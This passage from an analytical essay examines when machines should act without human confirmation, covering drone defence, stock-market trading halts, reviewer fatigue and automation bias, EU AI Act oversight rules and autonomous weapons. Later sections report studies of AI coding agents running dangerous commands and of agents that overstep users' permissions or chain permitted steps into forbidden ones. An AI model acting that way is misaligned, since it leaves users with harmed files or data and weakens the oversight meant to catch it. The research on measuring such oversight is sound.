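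An operator can also approve an attack on a group instead of on each drone. The directive already allows this for semi-autonomous weapons if the group is specific, such as a particular flight of aircraft. Just Security raises a problem with group approval on land, where a column of tanks could scatter after a commander approves an attack on it. A drone swarm could also scatter, and the weapon might then treat a friendly drone in the same area as part of the group.

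The base rate also favours autonomy during a mass attack. If a classifier has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and half of the small objects approaching a base are hostile, about 99% of the objects it flags will be hostile. If only one object in 1,000 is hostile, as might be true over an American city on an ordinary day, the figure is about 9%. A system could therefore normally require human confirmation but let a commander switch to autonomous fire when an attack begins. Patriot batteries show the danger of this arrangement, because they were still in automatic mode when friendly aircraft flew past.

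The case for speed is much weaker for most incursions at home. The commander of US Northern Command told reporters in 2025 that there were one or two a day at military installations, which is few enough for a person to assess each one. The best response may not be to fire. In a recent incursion Ross describes, a team found the drone's control station and caught the person using it. Hegseth's memoranda address delays of weeks or months in approving equipment, which an autonomous trigger would not shorten.

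Autonomous engagement would create new risks. Just Security lists hacking, unexpected interactions with the environment and unintended engagements. An enemy who learned that a system fired at metallic balloons could release hundreds of them to use up its interceptors or close an airport. Every unit running the same software would probably fire at them too.

The moral case for human judgment carries less weight when the target is a machine, and the Texas firings don't prove that people are better than software at deciding when to fire. People were in control both times and were wrong both times. Near Fort Hancock, a person could have asked CBP whether it owned the drone, but an autonomous laser could do so only if somebody had connected it to the right records.

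## Trading halts, where a false alarm can be undone

A trading halt is temporary and involves no physical action. If an exchange halts a share by mistake, people lose a few minutes of trading and perhaps a good price, but they can then resume trading, much as flights resumed when the FAA reopened the airspace over El Paso. US stock markets automatically halt trading about 43 times a day to prevent trades at absurd prices, which are harder to reverse than a halt.

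### Cancelled trades and the first breakers

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a staff study at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades.

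Cancelling a trade doesn't put everyone back where they were. Suppose a share worth $50 drops to $20 for a minute, and a trader buys one at $20 and sells it at $45. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader has to buy another share at $50 to deliver, and loses $5 instead of gaining $25. This risk can discourage people from trading in a volatile market, when their orders would help most. A cut-off is also harsh on people whose trades fall just short of it. In 2010, somebody who had sold that share at $20 would have got it back, but a sale at $21, a fall of 58%, would have stood.

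In June 2010, the exchanges began introducing single-stock circuit breakers. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, its main exchange paused trading for at least five minutes. The breakers covered the S&P 500 companies first and the remaining shares a year later.

These breakers reacted to completed trades, so a single erroneous trade could set one off, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* acknowledges. If somebody mistyped an order and sold a $50 share for $44, the sale went through and the breaker then stopped everybody else from trading the stock, even if nothing else was wrong with the market.

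### How limit up-limit down works

The exchanges replaced the breakers with a rule called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band of permitted prices. The middle of the band is the reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Computers recalculate this average continuously but update the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the current reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds.

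The band's width depends on the type of security and its closing price the day before. The table gives the percentages in force for most of the day, taken from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The committee represents the exchanges and FINRA, which run the plan.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
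| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large firms. It also contains the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. A leveraged fund multiplies the movements of whatever it tracks, and its band is multiplied by the same factor. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for Tier 1 and for the lowest-priced Tier 2 securities.

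Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $50, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. A large sell order uses up the bids near $50, and the lowest asking price falls to $47.50. The share then enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. People can still trade at $47.50 but no lower. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes.

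If neither happens, the main exchange pauses trading in the share on every market for five minutes. It then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. That price can be outside the old band. If the company has just announced bad news, the share might reopen at $42, with a new band from $39.90 to $44.10.

The limit state is a form of deferral in which other traders review the price. Anyone who thinks $47.50 is too low has a financial reason to buy, and 15 seconds is long enough for a trading program to do so. Similarly, the newer defibrillator software in Paris checked a clean signal before advising a shock.

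The rule limits how fast a price moves but not how far it can move in total. If the $50 share fell steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average would be about 2.5% above the latest price, and the reference price would be at most about 3.5% above it, so the share would never reach the edge of its 5% band. It would fall to about $27 in an hour without triggering a pause.

### How often trading stops

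In 2025, 10,763 of the 97,195 limit states (11%) became pauses. The plan covered about 10,800 securities, so they averaged about one pause each, although smaller companies' stocks were paused far more often. At five minutes each, the pauses took up about 0.005% of the average security's trading time that year.

An exchange can therefore accept many needless pauses, which are the wrongful actions here. If a needless pause does a fiftieth as much harm as letting bad trades through, the cost rule sets the threshold for pausing at about a 2% chance of bad trades. The exchange should then pause even when trading is 97% likely to be safe, although the same threshold would be indefensible for a poison trap.

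Nobody knows how many of the pauses are needless, partly because it isn't clear how to recognize a needless one. Moise and Flaherty checked whether prices returned to their earlier level within a minute of trading resuming. For Tier 1, they did after 83% of pauses in the summer of 2013 and 87% in the summer of 2014, though there were only 7 and 16 pauses in those periods. Moise and Flaherty treat these reversals as a sign that the limit state had not worked as intended, because the plan reserved pauses for real changes in a share's value.

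But a reversal could also mean that the pause worked, by preventing trades at a bad price until more buyers arrived. The exchanges later interpreted reversals this way when they argued for tighter bands. Settling the question would require a trial that randomly exempted some shares from pauses, and investors who sold those shares at the bottom would object. The Operating Committee's report counts events and compares them with volatility, but it doesn't estimate how many pauses helped.

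Moise and Flaherty also compared the new rule with the old breakers. Tier 1 pauses fell from 0.44 a day to 0.21, but Tier 2 pauses rose from 0.49 a day to 29. Over a third of those occurred between 9:45 and 9:50 a.m. At the time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading and narrowed at 9:45, and this narrowing itself triggered pauses because quotes that had been acceptable a moment earlier could now be outside the band.

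The rule was also meant to reduce clearly erroneous trades, which are priced so far from the market that an exchange may cancel them. The study used all cancelled trades as a stand-in and found no overall reduction. In Tier 1, 0.0011% of trades were cancelled under the old breakers, 0.0008% in the first phase of the new rule and 0.0011% in the second. The temporary improvement probably had another cause, because cancellations also fell in Tier 2, where the old breakers still applied. In Tier 2, cancellations rose in number once the new rule applied, although their share of trades fell from 0.0018% to 0.0015%.

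Cancelled trades are an imperfect measure, since people cancel trades for other reasons and the database misses some erroneous ones. The exchanges' assessment reached a different conclusion by counting all of a security's cancellations in a day as one event. Still, one reason for the poor result is that the bands for Tier 1 shares above $50 and Tier 2 shares above $25 could be wider than the guidelines for cancelling trades, so a trade could be inside the band and still be clearly erroneous.

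Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan 'Clearly Erroneous' Revamp* (2016) reports that the exchanges planned to remove this mismatch by letting every trade inside the bands stand. Reggie Browne, who ran fund trading at Cantor Fitzgerald, said that clearer cancellation rules had already made it possible to trade in "the stormiest of markets" without fear that the trades would be cancelled. A promise to let trades stand can therefore help prevent the price collapses that lead to calls for cancellation.

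### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, US shares opened sharply lower and the rule halted trading more than 1,200 times. The SEC counted 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, while the exchange operator Bats counted 1,529. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade association, gives more than 1,300. None of them explains how it counted, so it is unclear why the figures differ.

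Some of the confusion comes from mixing up halts with securities. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) refers to more than 1,200 stocks and funds, but one fund could halt several times. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, whereas Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* estimates that exchange-traded funds accounted for over 1,000, or about 85%. The Markets Media article on the planned revamp gives about 83%. If the 327 products had 85% of the SEC's total, each halted more than three times on average.

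Funds were vulnerable because their value depends on the shares they hold. InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of those shares did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened, because of the exchange's safeguards against a sell-off. Traders who normally buy funds that are cheaper than their holdings could not be sure what the holdings were worth. Fund prices plunged and set off the halts, so one safeguard had helped to trigger another.

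Reopening caused further trouble. ICI reports that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or resuming. Exchanges also had different rules for restarting. NYSE Arca, where many funds are listed, kept the reopening price within a set range of the last price. Some exchanges kept waiting orders, while others sent them back to brokers.

Such a range could slow a recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $48, but panic selling has pushed its last price down to $35. If the exchange allows a 10% change at reopening, the fund can restart no higher than $38.50. A 5% band would then put its upper limit at about $40.40. A quick rise towards $48 would set off another halt, because the rule applies to sudden recoveries as well as sudden falls.

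The evidence that halts slowed the recovery is suggestive but not conclusive. ICI has an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules instead of the design of funds, though *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a summary by the law firm Katten, says the SEC staff also examined the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the pauses in funds resulted from a surge in trading volume and a withdrawal of people willing to take the other side. Those conditions would have caused trouble under any rules. A large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and its holdings are listed on Nasdaq, so late openings at the NYSE can't explain all of the volatility.

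On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Bats counted only 68 halts. Its head of US markets presented this as a test of the new environment, but the comparison is weak evidence about the rules because most of the planned reforms were still to come and the two shocks were different. An amendment to the reopening process followed in January 2017.

### How the bands were chosen and changed

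The exchanges gave thinly traded securities wider bands because their prices normally move more. The SEC approved the rule as a pilot in May 2012, and the exchanges adjusted it as they gained experience, rather than calculating the percentages from a published limit on needless pauses. The pilot began in April 2013 with Tier 1 securities, outside the opening and closing periods, and expanded to Tier 2 from August. The SEC made the rule permanent in April 2019.

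Piloting trading halts on live markets was acceptable because a needless halt ends after a few minutes. Felixer operators can't take back the poison, so they have to begin in photo-only mode.

Two amendments dealt with problems at the opening. Originally, if a share did not trade in the opening auction, its first reference price was halfway between the best bid and the best offer. For a share worth $12 with a best bid of $10 and a best offer of $90, that would be $50. A 2016 amendment replaced this midpoint with the previous day's close. The amendment that made the plan permanent also narrowed the bands near the open and close. The bands no longer change at 9:45 a.m., so that change no longer causes false alarms.

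In September 2024, the SEC refused a request from exchanges to tighten the price bands for about 2,000 exchange-traded products (Federal Register, 2024). The exchanges wanted to move almost all of these products into Tier 1, which would have halved the usual band from 10% to 5%. They had looked at trades that the tighter bands would have blocked and found that prices usually moved back within minutes. They concluded that the tighter bands would have protected investors from bad prices.

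The SEC objected that this method could show a reversal when quotes had not moved. Suppose the best bid is $9, the best offer is $11, and somebody sells at $9. The exchanges would compare that $9 with the later midpoint, $10, and record a recovery even if neither quote had changed. When they compared midpoints with midpoints, one measure of reversal fell from 74% to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Other versions stayed above 60%.

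Pooling the products was also a problem, because 20 of about 2,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of the trades. The average was therefore almost no guide to the rest, just as a pooled error rate can hide how a cat trap affects devils. Some of the other products trade so rarely that a large price change between two trades may only reflect several hours of news. Tighter bands could have interrupted trading in them repeatedly for no good reason. Even for a five-minute halt, the SEC wanted evidence for the particular securities affected.

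The exchanges made no substantive amendments in 2025. Pauses rose 22% that year, but the Operating Committee saw no need to recalibrate the daytime bands.

The main change in 2026 concerns overnight trading, which the exchanges planned to launch late on Sunday 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets fixed price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. For most shares, the lower limit is 20% below the closing price or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and last sold at $52 could trade overnight between $40 and $62.40. For cheaper shares, the limits are at least $3 away from those prices, or $1 away if the shares closed below $1.

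Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches these limits. The share's main exchange may halt trading if the limits are holding back a justified price change, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. The exchange operator MEMX questioned in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) whether halts help when the limits are fixed. A pause is useful if more buyers and sellers arrive while it lasts, which may not happen at two in the morning.

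The exchanges chose 20% to match the trading venues that already operated overnight and did not base it on an estimate of errors. They will collect data from the first months and then propose a revised rule.

### Halting the whole market

Separate circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Until 2013, the triggers were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, and the Flash Crash was not broad enough to trip them.

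Market-wide halts are very rare. There was one in October 1997 and four in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), cited by Moise and Flaherty, studied the 1997 halt and found that traders sped up their activity as a halt became more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. People who fear being unable to sell later sell now, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Unlike a starfish facing a robot, traders know exactly where the threshold is and can respond to it.

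### What a pause costs

A needless pause does little harm if people can wait five minutes. Some can't, such as a fund that has to sell shares to repay its investors. Others learn less about what their holdings are worth, because markets incorporate news into prices through trading. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), also cited by Moise and Flaherty, found that the single-stock breakers reduced extreme price moves but made prices less efficient.

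A pause in one security can also affect others. Jiang, McInish and Upson (2009) found that when one security paused, related ones had heavier trading and became more expensive to trade. A calculation that treats each pause separately leaves out these effects. Traders could easily work around 43 pauses among more than 10,000 securities on an ordinary day in 2025. But on 24 August 2015, hundreds of funds stopped and restarted together, and each pause removed a price that traders needed to value something else. An exchange can therefore tolerate many needless pauses over a year but far fewer in the same hour.

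Shorter pauses would do less direct harm, but might also be less useful. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) compared two kinds of halt on Nasdaq in 1997 and 1998. Trading was more volatile and more expensive after five-minute pauses than after halts that lasted until the next morning and ended with a 90-minute reopening period. Because the exchange did not assign the two kinds at random, the length of the halt may not have caused the whole difference.

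## What human confirmation adds and when it fails

Exchanges pause trading without human confirmation because a needless pause ends in minutes. When an action is irreversible, designers often require confirmation, hoping a person will notice the machine's mistakes. In experiments, people often miss these mistakes, especially when they are rare.

### Three jobs for one person

A person who confirms a machine's action may check the machine's classification, check the surroundings or take responsibility for the action. COTSbot's supervisors checked its classifications by looking at its pictures. A rescuer using a defibrillator checks the surroundings by making sure that nobody is touching the patient before pressing the button. A commander who authorises an attack takes responsibility for it and may have to justify it to an inquiry.

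A person may be able to do one of these jobs and not the others. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" had authority over them but used it by accident. A rule that "a human must approve" leaves the human's job undefined, so it is hard to tell whether the rule is working. Evidence that people are bad at spotting misclassifications doesn't count against the defibrillator button, which serves a different purpose.

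### How many wrongful actions remain

The value of checking classifications is easy to calculate. If the machine proposes wrongful actions at rate f, and the person catches a share c of them, the rate that remains is

f(1 − c).

Suppose a machine proposes one wrongful action per 1,000 encounters. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors reduces the rate to one in 5,000, while a reviewer who catches 10% reduces it only to about one in 1,100.

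The formula holds only if researchers measured c on the errors the machine makes. Suppose they test a reviewer on pictures of starfish mixed with fish and divers, and the reviewer rejects 99% of the fish and divers. A robot that confuses starfish with spiky coral will send the reviewer pictures of coral, which are much harder to reject, so the reviewer's c at sea might be only 40%.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If they refuse a share r of these, the system's sensitivity falls from s to s(1 − r). A reviewer who refuses every action catches every error but makes the system useless, so a test should report both c and r.

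Adding a reviewer may also raise f, because engineers may choose a looser threshold if they expect the reviewer to catch the extra errors. If c is 70%, the system is still safer than before when f doubles. But if f rises from 1 to 5 per 1,000 encounters, 1.5 wrongful actions per 1,000 remain after review, which is more than before the reviewer was added.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people catch dangerous commands from an AI agent. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they approved or refused commands as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

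The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The results also show why c has to be measured on the machine's own errors. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, we would expect them to have blocked 13.6%, or about 16. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have cut the number getting through only from 116 to 110.

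Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk, and they may not have known which files mattered. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment covered only coding, and the results may not apply to someone looking at a photograph of an animal. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop from 17% to 5%.

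Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, so we know c but not r. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to explain easily. Willison (2026), an independent developer, was convinced that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

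Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved commands manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

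Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That could be good advice if people check a few important requests more carefully than they check a long series of routine ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why people miss rare errors

The testers may have done poorly because of fatigue, or because each saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of objects people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

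Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. The service's 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't notice which cases were part of the study. About 1% of all the cases they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening were found by all six.

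Besides differing in how common cancer was, the two settings differed in that the second was a laboratory session with no real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated and therefore less accurate, yet they did better in the laboratory.

The effect may be stronger for even rarer objects. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

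*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when an object was rare, people were about as good at telling images with the object from images without it, but needed more evidence before saying it was there. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though there were signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

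It is partly reasonable for a reviewer to need more evidence before overruling a machine that seldom makes errors. An ambiguous picture is less likely to show an error by such a machine, so under the cost rule the reviewer should approve more of the doubtful cases. Needing more evidence becomes a problem when a wrongful action does far more harm than a needless refusal and the reviewer doesn't allow for that.

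In human confirmation, the machine's mistakes are the rare thing the reviewer has to find, so c depends on f, and improving the machine can make its reviewer less effective. If the mammography figures applied here, a reviewer would miss 12% of the errors when half of the machine's proposals are wrong, leaving 6 wrongful actions per 100 proposals. When only 1% are wrong, the reviewer would miss 30% of the errors, leaving 0.3. The machine's error rate falls by a factor of 50, but the rate of wrongful actions falls by a factor of only 20. Improving the machine is still worthwhile, but a c measured on the old version will be too high for the new one.

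Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. A reviewer who keeps hearing that their approvals were correct comes to expect no errors. Many real reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

Researchers have tried to counteract the effect by making errors seem more common. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, a short burst of images with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each image.

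Inserting known errors is still useful for measuring c. Evans and colleagues suggested using their method for routine audits of radiologists, and Anthropic's swapped prompts did the same for programmers. The auditor has to make sure that a wrong answer causes no harm, which is easy with a fake command but would need great care with a weapon.

A smaller experiment was more favourable to human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of routine tasks, such as sending messages and making purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those 7, slightly more than the roughly 54% that an automated reviewer blocked.

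Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain this. Unwanted actions were common, and there were only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language. The participants also knew the agent's task, so they needed no technical knowledge to judge whether an action went beyond it. Human confirmation may therefore help more when people have to judge what the user wanted than when they have to predict what a command will do.

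### When the machine's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer before they give their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer and discount evidence against it. The crews who fired Patriot missiles at friendly aircraft had learned to trust the system this way.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

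| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how often doctors using a real product make mistakes.

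Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On those scans, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without AI but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to conclude that experts are immune.

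Advice can improve a reviewer's overall accuracy but make them worse at catching the machine's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the feedback helps on average if it is right more than about 26% of the time. But if the reviewer's job is to stop wrongful actions, only the cases where the machine is wrong affect c, and in those cases the feedback lowered accuracy.

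Participants in that study had given their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This may be one reason the drop was smaller than in the Dratsch experiment, although the tasks were too different to be sure. Asking reviewers to record an answer first would also let designers measure how often reviewers change their answers after seeing the machine's. This step takes longer, so it is more practical for reviewing a hospital scan than for responding to an incoming missile.

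Reviewers may see that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors judged breast images alongside incorrect AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate. A test of c should therefore record whether people stop the action as well as whether they recognise the error.

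### Approving a command or a whole plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that a person's attention is more useful for reviewing plans than single commands.

The two percentages don't prove that conclusion, though it is plausible. If more than 97% of commands are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger. Researchers could compare the two kinds of check by repeating Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

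Other evidence also suggests that single commands are a poor place for the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a short script can look routine even if the script deletes a folder. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which makes c zero for any command in those sessions unless the user turns the checks back on.

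*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the separate problem that several acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a user has forbidden an agent to share customer records. The agent asks to copy the records into a folder, and later asks to make the folder public. Each request might be reasonable on its own, and the user may have forgotten the first by the time they approve the second. A reviewer who sees the whole plan is more likely to notice the combination.

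But a plan may leave out the detail that matters. A person might reasonably approve "Delete the old backups", and the agent might then choose the wrong ones. Approving the plan therefore can't replace a check just before an irreversible step, when the agent has selected the files to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer.

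Companies have begun asking people to confirm fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This approach, called deferral, should reduce reviewers' fatigue. It should also help with the rare-error problem, because a larger share of the cases that reach the reviewer will be wrong. But the reviewer can't catch errors in actions that the system rates as both low-impact and certain.

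Letting people write rules in advance can also reduce prompts, but it worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that had to approve each action. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference.

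### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in certain sensitive uses and in some regulated products. It doesn't apply to purely military systems. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

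For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum for c. It also doesn't explain how being aware of automation bias would prevent that bias. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment presumably knew that software could be wrong, but they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Standards or guidance could address this by requiring manufacturers to test how many of the system's errors users catch.

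The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would let 9% through if their mistakes were independent. If both tend to mistake the same lookalikes for the suspect, they could let through nearly 30%.

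Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also moved machinery, which would include many farm robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add rules to the machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

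### Whether a person must decide even if the machine is accurate

So far, the case for confirmation has depended on how many errors people catch, so it would disappear if a machine became so accurate that a reviewer added nothing. Some critics of autonomous weapons think a person should decide even then.

Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 with a Harvard Law School clinic, wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 70 countries support a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The directive aims to minimise failures, but says this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging may be right for a weapon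 that targets people or lacks meaningful human control.

On this view, a lower error rate isn't enough to justify removing human confirmation. A classifier can correctly identify someone as an enemy soldier, but killing that soldier would still be wrong if they were trying to surrender. Engineers might train the software to recognise surrender, but if it failed, a court could ask a commander to justify the killing but couldn't hold the software responsible.

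One objection to banning autonomous weapons is that more people could be wrongly killed. If soldiers wrongly killed five people in some set of operations and an autonomous weapon would have wrongly killed one, requiring human decisions would have led to four more deaths. Supporters of a ban would have to accept those deaths or argue that nobody could establish such figures reliably before using the weapon.

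*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) offers a stronger reply because it accepts that a person must be responsible. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argues that this responsibility lies in the decision to authorise force and use the weapon. Some missiles already find their own targets after launch, when nobody can recall them, yet a commander is still accountable for firing them. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship, and an operator switches on that mode when there are too many threats for a person to handle. Horowitz says "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet.

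This reply shows that accountability doesn't require approval of every shot, nor does such approval guarantee it. If operators have only a few seconds and no information beyond the software's label, their approval mainly gives investigators someone to blame. A commander with time to study the weapon's test results and limit where it operates may be better able to take responsibility.

The reply is weaker for weapons that attack people. Judging whether someone is surrendering or is a civilian depends on what that person is doing at the time, which a commander can't know hours earlier. Horowitz also thinks it would be harder to show that autonomous weapons work against individual people than against ships or planes. Human Rights Watch says the directive's exception for defending against attacking equipment "may be legitimate". The two sides are therefore closer on guns that shoot down missiles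 than on drones that attack soldiers.

Authorising a machine in advance also makes its test results more important. Someone who arms a Felixer can meaningfully take responsibility only if the photo-only trial was good enough to show what the trap is likely to shoot.

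## How much testing a low error rate requires, and who certifies it

A short photo-only trial is weak evidence that the trap meets its error limit, even if the trap makes no mistakes. The stricter the limit, the more encounters the trial needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a trap wrongly selects a share p of passing non-targets, and each pass is independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean trial would be unlikely, so we can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest p that survives is the solution of

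(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a trial of n passes produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial therefore needs 3/0.005 = 600 error-free passes to bring the bound down to the 0.5% in the Australian trap rule. The hypothetical fleet of 50 traps, limited to one wrongful firing a year, needed an error rate of one in 730,000, and showing that would take about 2.2 million error-free passes.

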